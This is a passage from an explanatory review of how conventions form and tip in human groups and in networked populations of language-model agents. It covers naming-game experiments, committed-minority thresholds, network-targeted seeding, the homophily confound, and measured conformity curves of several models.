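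Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran this game online with people who did not know how large their group was or how its members were linked. In some groups of 24, each person met only the same four neighbours on a ring. In others, each person had four neighbours in a random network, and in a third set, anyone could meet anyone.

Only the groups in which anyone could meet anyone agreed on a single name. On the ring, neighbours soon matched one another, but different parts of the ring adopted different names. Several names also survived in the random network. When everyone could meet everyone, agreement was slow at first because a name that worked with one partner usually failed with the next. These failures kept small clusters from forming around rival names. Eventually one name gained a small lead by chance, then spread to the whole group. The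 same happened in larger groups of up to 96 people.

The patchwork on the ring network resembles the coexistence equilibria described earlier. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms and conventions* (Ye and Zino, 2024) gives a real example, which is the hand on which Europeans wear a wedding ring. Nearly everyone within a country usually follows the same custom, but the custom differs between countries. In the Netherlands, Protestants wear the ring on the right hand and Catholics on the left.

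Because the experiment had a limited number of rounds, it can show that local networks delay agreement, but not that the patchwork would last forever. In computer models of the naming game on a line, the borders between names move at random until only one name is left. The number of interactions each player needs to reach agreement grows roughly with the square of the population on a line, and with its square root when everybody can meet everybody. Doubling the population therefore makes agreement take about four times as long on a line, but only about 1.4 times as long in a mixed group.

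### Overturning a convention

A few people who always use a different action from the group's convention, whatever their neighbours do, may be able to replace that convention. They are called a committed minority. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola and colleagues (2018) let ten online groups of roughly 20 to 30 people establish a name in the naming game. The researchers then introduced confederates who used only a new name, and varied the confederates' share of the group.

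Minorities of less than 25 per cent failed to change the convention. Once the minority made up about a quarter of the group, it could win over most of the others. In this experiment everyone could meet everyone else, so the minority did not benefit from a favourable place in the network.

A quarter may seem too small, since a player who met the new name only a quarter of the time would do better with the old one. The explanation is that people judge from a limited number of recent meetings. Suppose that each ordinary player remembers the last 12 partners, uses whichever name was more common among them, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. In a large population where a share C is committed to the new name, chance gives some ordinary players an unrepresentative sample:

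- If C is 20 per cent, about 1 per cent of the ordinary players will have seen enough of the new name to use it. They raise its total share to just under 21 per cent, and it settles a little above that.
- If C is 25 per cent, about 3 per cent of the ordinary players use the new name at first. Its total share rises to 27.6 per cent, which makes misleading samples more common and raises it further, to 29.1 and then 30.1 per cent. The growth never stalls, and the new name eventually takes over.

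In this calculation the tipping point is about 24 per cent, close to the experimental result. Centola and colleagues had predicted about 25 per cent from a similar model of players with limited memories.

The calculation also shows why the tipping point is not always 25 per cent. Players who copied only their last partner would eventually adopt the convention of a committed minority of any size. Players with much longer memories would hardly ever see a misleading sample, and the tipping point would approach one half if the two names were equally good. The tipping point would be lower if the new convention had a higher payoff. On a network with fixed neighbours, it would also depend on where the committed players were, for the same reasons that the choice of seed matters.

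Confederates do not mind losing money, but ordinary people who want change have to bear the cost of being among the first. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, studied groups without confederates. Participants' preferences gradually shifted away from a norm until keeping it harmed the group. Anyone who abandoned the norm early paid a penalty for failing to match others.

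A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon a norm in 96 per cent of cases. Many groups kept a harmful norm even though most members would have gained from a change. This remained common when participants could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Measures that helped people reach a common understanding of the benefits of change enabled most groups to abandon the norm. The first people to change tended to be more willing to take risks and more averse to conformity.

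Centola and colleagues show how many determined people are enough to overturn a convention, but Andreoni and colleagues show that such people may not come forward even when almost everyone would benefit from the change. The success of common understanding also supports Reich's point that models in which people decide separately overstate how stuck people are if they can act together.

Conventions can last for a long time and then change quickly. Ye and Zino describe footbinding in rural China, which the government first tried to abolish in 1665. At the start of the twentieth century, the great majority of women in northern rural counties still underwent it. People in northern and central China began to abandon it in the 1910s, and the norm changed completely over about 30 years. In a less consequential example, Spanish writers switched from *solo* ("only") to *sólo* in the late nineteenth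 century and quickly returned to *solo* in the 2010s, perhaps because it is easier to type on an American keyboard. Both histories are compatible with a tipping point, but a sudden change in law, schooling or technology could produce a similar pattern even if nobody cared what their neighbours did.

### Seeding in the field

If a programme can train only a few people in each village, whom it should choose depends on how many trained acquaintances it takes to persuade someone. If one is enough, the trainees should be far apart in the social network so that they reach different people. If it takes two, the trainees should have acquaintances in common.

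*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) tested these strategies in 200 villages in Malawi. The technology was pit planting, in which farmers grow maize in small pits that hold water. The researchers mapped who knew whom, then trained two farmers per village. They randomly assigned each village to one of four ways of choosing the pair. In some villages, a government extension worker chose them. In others, the researchers used a model in which one informed contact is enough, a model in which farmers need several, or a cheaper version that used the distance between homes in place of the social network.

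Choosing trainees with a threshold model led to more adoption than letting the extension worker choose them. The pattern of learning also suggested that most farmers needed to hear from more than one person before adopting. This is good evidence for thresholds because the researchers randomly assigned the method of choosing trainees. It is weaker evidence for a coordination game because, as with hybrid seed, the threshold probably reflects how much evidence farmers wanted rather than a benefit from matching others.

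*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) had already shown that the arrangement of links can affect adoption. Centola randomly assigned 1,528 people to online health communities, where they received a message whenever one of their assigned contacts joined a health forum. Everyone in a matched pair of networks had the same number of contacts, but the contacts overlapped in one network and were linked at random in the other. On average, 54 per cent of people joined in the overlapping networks and 38 per cent in the random ones. People were more likely to join after receiving messages from several contacts. Joining took little effort and people did not have to keep deciding whether to stay, so the experiment does not establish the effect of long links on conventions that people can easily drop.

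A simpler way of choosing whom to treat can also work, without an expensive map of the whole village's social network. In *Induction of Social Contagion for Diverse Outcomes in Structured Experiments in Isolated Villages*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) studied a 22-month health education programme in 176 villages in Honduras. In some villages, they chose households at random. In others, they chose random people, asked them to name friends, and gave the programme to the friends' households. People with many friends are more likely to be named. The second method needed fewer treated households to reach a given level of uptake across the village. Knowledge spread more easily than behaviour, as the distinction between simple and complex contagion would suggest.

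### Why clusters of adopters do not prove influence

Outside experiments, people who adopt a new behaviour often have friends who have adopted it too. Influence between friends would produce this pattern, but so would homophily, the tendency of people with similar tastes to become friends. Friends may also adopt the behaviour for the same external reason, such as shared exposure to advertising or a good local supplier.

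Homophily alone can have a large effect. Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, and people have friends only in their own group. Each person independently adopts a new app, with probability 50 per cent in one group and 10 per cent in the other. A friend of an adopter then has a 43 per cent chance of being an adopter, compared with 24 per cent for a friend of someone who has not adopted. A researcher who did not know about the two groups could easily mistake this difference for influence.

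Charles Manski described a further difficulty in 1993, which he called the reflection problem. If a person's behaviour affects the group and the group's behaviour affects the person, a correlation between the two does not show how strong either effect is. Knowing who adopted first is not enough to identify influence, because people with a strong taste for novelty may adopt early and their slightly less keen friends a little later, without any influence between them. Shalizi and Thomas (2011), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that data on networks and behaviour are generally not enough to separate influence from similarity between friends if unobserved traits affect both friendship and adoption.

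In *Distinguishing Influence-Based Contagion from Homophily-Driven Diffusion in Dynamic Networks* (2009), Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan tried to separate influence from homophily, the tendency of similar people to be connected, in the adoption of a mobile service among 27.4 million users of an instant-messaging network. They compared people with similar characteristics and past behaviour and found that homophily explained more than half of the apparent contagion. Methods that ignored homophily overestimated influence by 300 to 700 per cent. Even the lower estimate of influence may be too high, because the comparison could account only for traits that the researchers observed.

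The same problem affects a classic diffusion study mentioned at the start, of American doctors who began to prescribe tetracycline. In *Medical Innovation Revisited*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) added data on the drug companies' advertising to the original records. When they controlled for it, the evidence that doctors had influenced one another disappeared.

Random assignment can avoid these problems, depending on what researchers assign. In Malawi, the method of choosing trainees was randomly assigned, so it could not depend on villagers' existing interest in pit planting. In Centola's online communities, contacts were randomly assigned, so participants could not choose people like themselves. Both designs can therefore detect influence. To estimate an adoption threshold, researchers would also need to vary how many of a person's contacts adopt, as laboratory experiments do, because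 people with several adopting friends may differ from those with only one.

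## Populations of language models on networks

A large language model is a program that continues a text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or part of a word. In 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of these models play the naming game, in which pairs earn points for producing the same word. The groups settled on a shared word without central direction, as people had done when anyone could be paired with anyone. Later studies have varied the size of the group and placed the players on networks. Language models are convenient for testing theories of local interaction because a researcher can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times and count its answers, without it remembering the earlier trials as a person would.

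### How a language model becomes a player

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used a prompt designed by Ashery and colleagues. Before each choice, the model receives this prompt, which contains the rules, a record of up to five recent rounds and instructions for formatting the answer. The record lists the player's word and the partner's word in each round, whether they matched, and the player's score. A match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50, but the points are only numbers in the text. The stated aim is to collect as many points as possible. The prompt suggests no strategy and does not mention the size of the group or how partners meet.

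Since every match has the same payoff, the adoption threshold q is one half. With two words, a player should choose the one the next partner is more likely to use.

Asking a model for every choice is slow in a large population, so Flint and colleagues extracted each model's policy, a table of the probability that the model gives to each word in each state of its memory. With two words, a round has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five rounds has 1,365 possible states. Simulated players, called agents, then draw their choices from the table. These simulations closely matched runs with live models.

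A language model gives each possible word a score w and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(w/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. This is the formula of the logit rule, with scores in place of payoffs and 1/T in place of the precision β. But the scores come from the model's training and from everything in the prompt, so a model may favour one of two words with equal payoffs. The formula alone does not show that the model responds to payoffs as the logit rule assumes.

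### Why the group may prefer a different word

Flint and colleagues tested four models on eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", chosen because models tend to be biased about them. A model's first choice, made with an empty memory, poorly predicted what a group would choose. Meta's Llama 3.1 initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more of its agents tended to settle on "gay". All four models were about equally likely to begin with "her", yet groups converged on "her" for two of the models and on "his" for the other two.

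A model's first choice does not show how it responds to a record of past rounds. Suppose a model is equally likely to start with either word, but slightly more likely to choose "her" after a mixed record. Each choice of "her" adds another "her" to a partner's memory, so the small difference can accumulate until the whole group uses "her". In effect, the model's threshold for adopting "her" is below one half.

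The outcome was more predictable in larger groups. At the smallest of four group sizes, agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4o settled on "African" rather than "White" in 63 per cent of runs, and at the largest they always did. A few chance matches can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large one they average out and the bias in the agents' responses decides it. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The risk-dominant action has a similar advantage in the theory of random errors, but there the advantage comes from its payoffs, while here the payoffs are equal and it comes from the model's bias.

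### Memory on small networks

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, placed 16 agents on each of eight networks in which everyone has three neighbours. The agents used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and chose among ten letters. In each of 1,600 rounds, two linked agents played each other for the same points as before. The prompt did not identify the partner, so an agent could not choose its letter based on which neighbour it faced. This is close to the single-action rule of a local interaction game.

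The researchers gave agents a memory of 2, 5 or 10 rounds and completed 18 runs for each combination of the eight networks and three memory lengths, or 432 in all. Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between agents and little clustering. The other four, which they called centralised, had longer paths and in most cases tight clusters. "Centralised" here does not mean that a few agents had more links than the rest.

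| | Memory of 2 rounds | Memory of 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Decentralised: rounds until settled** | 419 | 615 |
| **Decentralised: pairs matching at the end** | 99.6% | 85.2% |
| **Centralised: rounds until settled** | 926 | 190 |
| **Centralised: pairs matching at the end** | 94.2% | 89.1% |

A longer memory slowed settling on the decentralised networks and greatly sped it up on the centralised ones. A population has settled when the number of letters in use stays close to its final level, which may be more than one. With a long memory, the agents in a cluster soon have records full of the cluster's letter, and an occasional meeting with an outsider changes them little. The clusters then settle quickly on different letters, much as cohesive groups keep different actions in equilibrium. With a memory of two rounds, one or two meetings with outsiders can erase the local letter from an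 agent's record.

On all eight networks, agents that connected different parts of the network matched their partners less often than other agents did. The difference was smallest when agents had the shortest memory. Longer memory also left more letters in use on both kinds of network, so a designer who wants every agent to follow one standard should probably not give agents the longest possible memory.

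Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then tested whether fictitious play, which uses partners' past choices, or reinforcement learning, which uses each letter's past payoffs, better predicted the agents' choices. Suppose an agent tried M and then P, and both partners chose Y. Fictitious play predicts that the agent will choose Y. Reinforcement learning predicts only that the agent will avoid M and P, and doesn't favor Y over the seven other untried letters. With each rule's values in the logit formula, fictitious play fitted the choices better at every memory length.

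The instructions may explain part of this result. They told the model to use its history to decide which letter was most likely to succeed in the next round. This nearly describes fictitious play. A prompt that only reported the score might produce different behaviour.

### Agreement on large networks

Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed between 1,000 and 100,000 agents on networks, using the policies extracted from the same four models. They compared three kinds of random network with a population in which any two agents can meet. In the first kind, most agents have only a handful of links, but a few hubs have up to about 100 in a population of 10,000. The second is nearly uniform, with an average of just under five links per agent. In the third and sparsest, every agent has exactly four links.

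For three of the models, agreement was fastest when everyone could meet everyone and slowest on the sparsest network. Agents based on Alibaba's QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long on the sparsest network as when everyone could meet everyone, depending on the words. With 16 links each, they took at most 1.8 times as long. For Llama, however, the network made no clear difference to speed with some words, and the order was reversed for three word pairs.

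Apart from two word pairs with Llama, every run reached agreement on every network. If people behave like these models, the human groups on random networks where each person had four neighbours might also have agreed in a longer session.

The network changed which word won in only two of 42 combinations of model and words, both with GPT-4o. In large populations where everyone could meet everyone, "she" always beat "he". On the sparsest network, however, "he" won 95 per cent of runs with 10,000 agents and every run with 100,000. Chance cannot explain this reversal, because it became more common in the larger population, where chance would matter less.

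With the two exceptional pairs, Llama agents never reached agreement in populations of 1,000 or more where everyone could meet everyone. With "young" and "old", both words stayed in use indefinitely. The same agents always reached agreement when placed on the sparsest network, typically within 80 rounds even with 100,000 agents. Each agent has two meetings per round on average. They also always reached agreement when placed on the nearly uniform network, but almost never when placed on the one with hubs. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled everyone's neighbours before every meeting, the agents never reached agreement.

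Fixed neighbours therefore have an effect separate from that of their number. Two agents that meet repeatedly can agree while the rest of the population is still divided, and their agreement may then spread. With most other words, such local agreements hindered wider agreement, because different neighbourhoods had to give up different words. Reshuffling typically shortened the time to agreement by 14 per cent, and by 45 per cent in the ten slowest cases. For "more" and "less", fixed neighbours were hardly ever enough to produce agreement.

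### Where a committed minority has most influence

Passaro and colleagues also measured how large a committed minority must be to overturn an established word in a population of 10,000. On the network with hubs, the median size needed was 3 per cent if the committed agents were at the hubs, 16 per cent if they were in random positions and 35 per cent if they were in the positions with the fewest links. The order was the same for all four models, although in some Llama cases the minorities were too small to distinguish.

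Hubs have more influence because other agents meet them more often. In the network's distribution of links, the best-connected 3 per cent of agents have about 16 per cent of all link ends, as do the 35 per cent with the fewest links. On the nearly uniform network, the medians were 6, 13 and 15 per cent of agents, and each of these groups has about 13 per cent of the link ends. So in the typical case, the committed agents had to make up about the same share of other agents' contacts wherever they were in the network. One would expect this if agents respond to the share of their partners who use a word, as in a threshold model.

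The required share still varies greatly between models and words. These are the medians for committed agents in random positions:

| Model | Word to overturn | Four neighbours each | Everyone linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | Preferred | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| | Other | 5.1% | 10.2% |
| **Phi-4 (Microsoft)** | Preferred | 12.8% | 28.8% |
| | Other | 10.2% | 26.2% |
| **QwQ-32B** | Preferred | 42.2% | 43.5% |
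| | Other | 7.0% | 23.0% |
| **Llama 3.1** | Preferred | 30.7% | 23.7% |
| | Other | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The preferred word is the word the population usually settles on when everyone can meet everyone. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, a smaller committed minority could overturn a convention on the sparse network, so tests in which everyone can meet everyone would overstate how well a convention resists attack. Overturning Llama's preferred word took a larger minority on the sparse network. In some other Llama cases, an established word collapsed even without committed agents.

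The tipping point of 25 per cent found in experiments with people therefore does not hold for language models in general. Ashery and colleagues had already found tipping points between 2 and 67 per cent, depending on the model, in groups where anyone could meet anyone.

### How strongly models follow a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied a task without points or memory. An agent sees a list of all the other agents with the option that each supports, and replies with the option it wants to support. Let m be the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. For nine of the ten models tested, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

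P(m) = ½(tanh(Fm) + 1),

where F is the majority force. (They write β for F, but here β stands for the precision of choice.)

This curve is the logit rule in different notation. It equals 1/(1 + e^(−2Fm)), where m is the difference in average payoff between the two options if matching a contact is worth 1. The majority force F is therefore half the precision β. When F is 1 and 60 per cent support an option, an agent chooses it about 60 per cent of the time, so a small majority hardly changes. When F is 2, the agent chooses it 69 per cent of the time and the majority grows. When F is below 1, the majority shrinks.

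Full agreement requires a stronger force F. Even when all the others agree, each agent dissents with a probability of about e^(−2F), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2F) dissenters at any time. This number is below one only if F > ln(N)/2.

For most models, F fell as the group grew. By contrast, under the two versions of the logit rule described earlier, F would stay constant if agents responded to average payoffs and rise in proportion to the number of contacts if they responded to total payoffs. De Marzo and colleagues concluded that each model has a critical group size, above which full agreement takes impractically long. They estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no limit up to 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. De Marzo and colleagues compared these limits with the roughly 200 relationships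 that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar thought a person can maintain.

Itkin (2026) suggests a simpler explanation in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*. Some models have trouble detecting a narrow majority in a long list. The models Itkin tested recognised a 75 per cent majority in a list of any length, but some became less sensitive to narrow majorities as the list grew. GPT-4o's majority force no longer fell with group size when Itkin gave it the number of supporters of each option, or when Itkin asked only which option was more common. This is good evidence that the limit comes from reading the list rather than from a weaker tendency to follow the majority in large groups. However, De Marzo and colleagues had found no major decline in simple counting tasks, so the exact cause may depend on the wording.

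Two newer models in Itkin's test, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, counted perfectly and showed no size limit. Itkin also reports no limit for a DeepSeek model with a majority force of about 1.9, but under a weaker definition of agreement. At that force, about 97 per cent of a large population would support the same option. The limit would be about 45 agents under De Marzo and colleagues' standard of full agreement.

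### When a simple rule predicts the group

A single response curve can predict a group's behavior well if all agents face the same kind of situation. For example, the logit curve closely predicted how long groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree. On most networks, however, some agents have more contacts than others.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) tested whether this matters. Their 1,000 agents, based on the small model Mistral 7B, decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Agents could not undo a share, so this was a one-way cascade and not a coordination game. Baumann and Starnini first asked the model the same question 200 times for each combination of post, number of accounts followed and number of those accounts that had shared it.

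The agents' answers fitted neither a fixed proportion nor a fixed number of sharing contacts. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shared at most 1 per cent of the time. With 20 sharers among 100 contacts, it shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts had an even chance of sharing when around 30 per cent of their contacts shared, while those with 152 contacts needed only around 10 per cent. In a coordination game, the adoption threshold q would be the same for both.

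Averaging the responses over different numbers of contacts led to poor predictions. On a network with hubs, the average curve predicted that a tiny seed would set off a large cascade, but the live agents needed a seed of 6 to 15 per cent. For a post about gun rights on a sparse network, the average curve failed to predict a cascade that happened. An agent with one sharer among three contacts shared this post 82 per cent of the time, but the average curve gave 45 per cent.

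The responses measured separately for each number of contacts predicted nearly all the cascades well. Baumann and Starnini note that this is to be expected, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers. Researchers must therefore measure a model's response in the situations that will arise on the network. Passaro and colleagues could use one policy everywhere because their agents met one partner at a time and did not know how many neighbours they had.

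An agent's own earlier answer can also affect its next one. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), Mehdizadeh and Hilbert told agents their previous answer to a yes-or-no question and the percentage of peers who disagreed. The chance of switching rose with that percentage in an S-shaped curve, as the logit rule predicts, but the threshold depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched only when more than 70 per cent of peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini could switch when only a minority did. The threshold also differed between switching from yes to no and from no to yes.

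In a coordination game with two actions, the share of neighbours who must disagree with a player before it switches is q in one direction and 1 − q in the other, so the two shares add up to one. If an agent needs 70 per cent of its neighbours to disagree in both directions, the shares add up to 1.4, as if switching itself lowered the agent's payoff. Two groups could then keep different answers even if each member had only 30 per cent of its neighbours in its own group. A model with a single threshold would wrongly predict that one answer would spread.

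Other agents' answers may also be evidence about what is true. In *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Han, Tan and colleagues had seven agents judge whether news claims were true. In most versions of the experiment, the researchers' own formula combined the agents' answers, so those results are weak evidence of how models conform. In another, the agents revised their own answers after reading their neighbours' responses. Linking every GPT-4o agent to all the others, instead of to two neighbours, cut the time groups took to agree from 6.9 rounds to 5.0 and raised their accuracy from 71 to 76 per cent. Han and colleagues warn that dense networks can also spread confident but wrong answers. A threshold model may predict how soon such a group agrees, but it does not predict whether the group's answer will be right.

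### How far the results apply

Most of these experiments used models much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, and Itkin's results show that a limit found in older models can disappear in newer ones. There is some evidence that different models make similar choices. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert showed 240 of Gemini's decisions to two other models, which agreed with Gemini about 95 per cent of the time. But the disagreements in the other 5 per cent could lead to a different outcome, as rare errors did in Mäs and Helbing's experiments with people.

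Extracted policies make it possible to simulate 100,000 agents, but only in very simple games. A policy table for two words and five remembered rounds has 1,365 entries, while one for ten words would have about 10 billion. Agents in practical use can talk, plan ahead and recognise past partners, any of which might help them agree more easily than the simulated agents do.

The models' built-in preferences make it hard to separate the effect of a network from the effect of the words. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that in a group based on a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3 per cent could replace one word with another, while the reverse change required more than 63 per cent. Researchers often check for such preferences by looking at first choices, as Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did with their ten letters, but the groups choosing between "her" and "his" showed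 that this check is not enough.

In these naming games, no convention had a higher payoff than another. The games therefore cannot show whether language models would choose a risk-dominant action over a payoff-dominant one, or whether they make fewer mistakes when mistakes reduce their payoffs more, as the logit rule requires. An experiment could test both by running the earlier game in which A is risk-dominant and B is payoff-dominant, then repeating it with all payoffs multiplied by ten.
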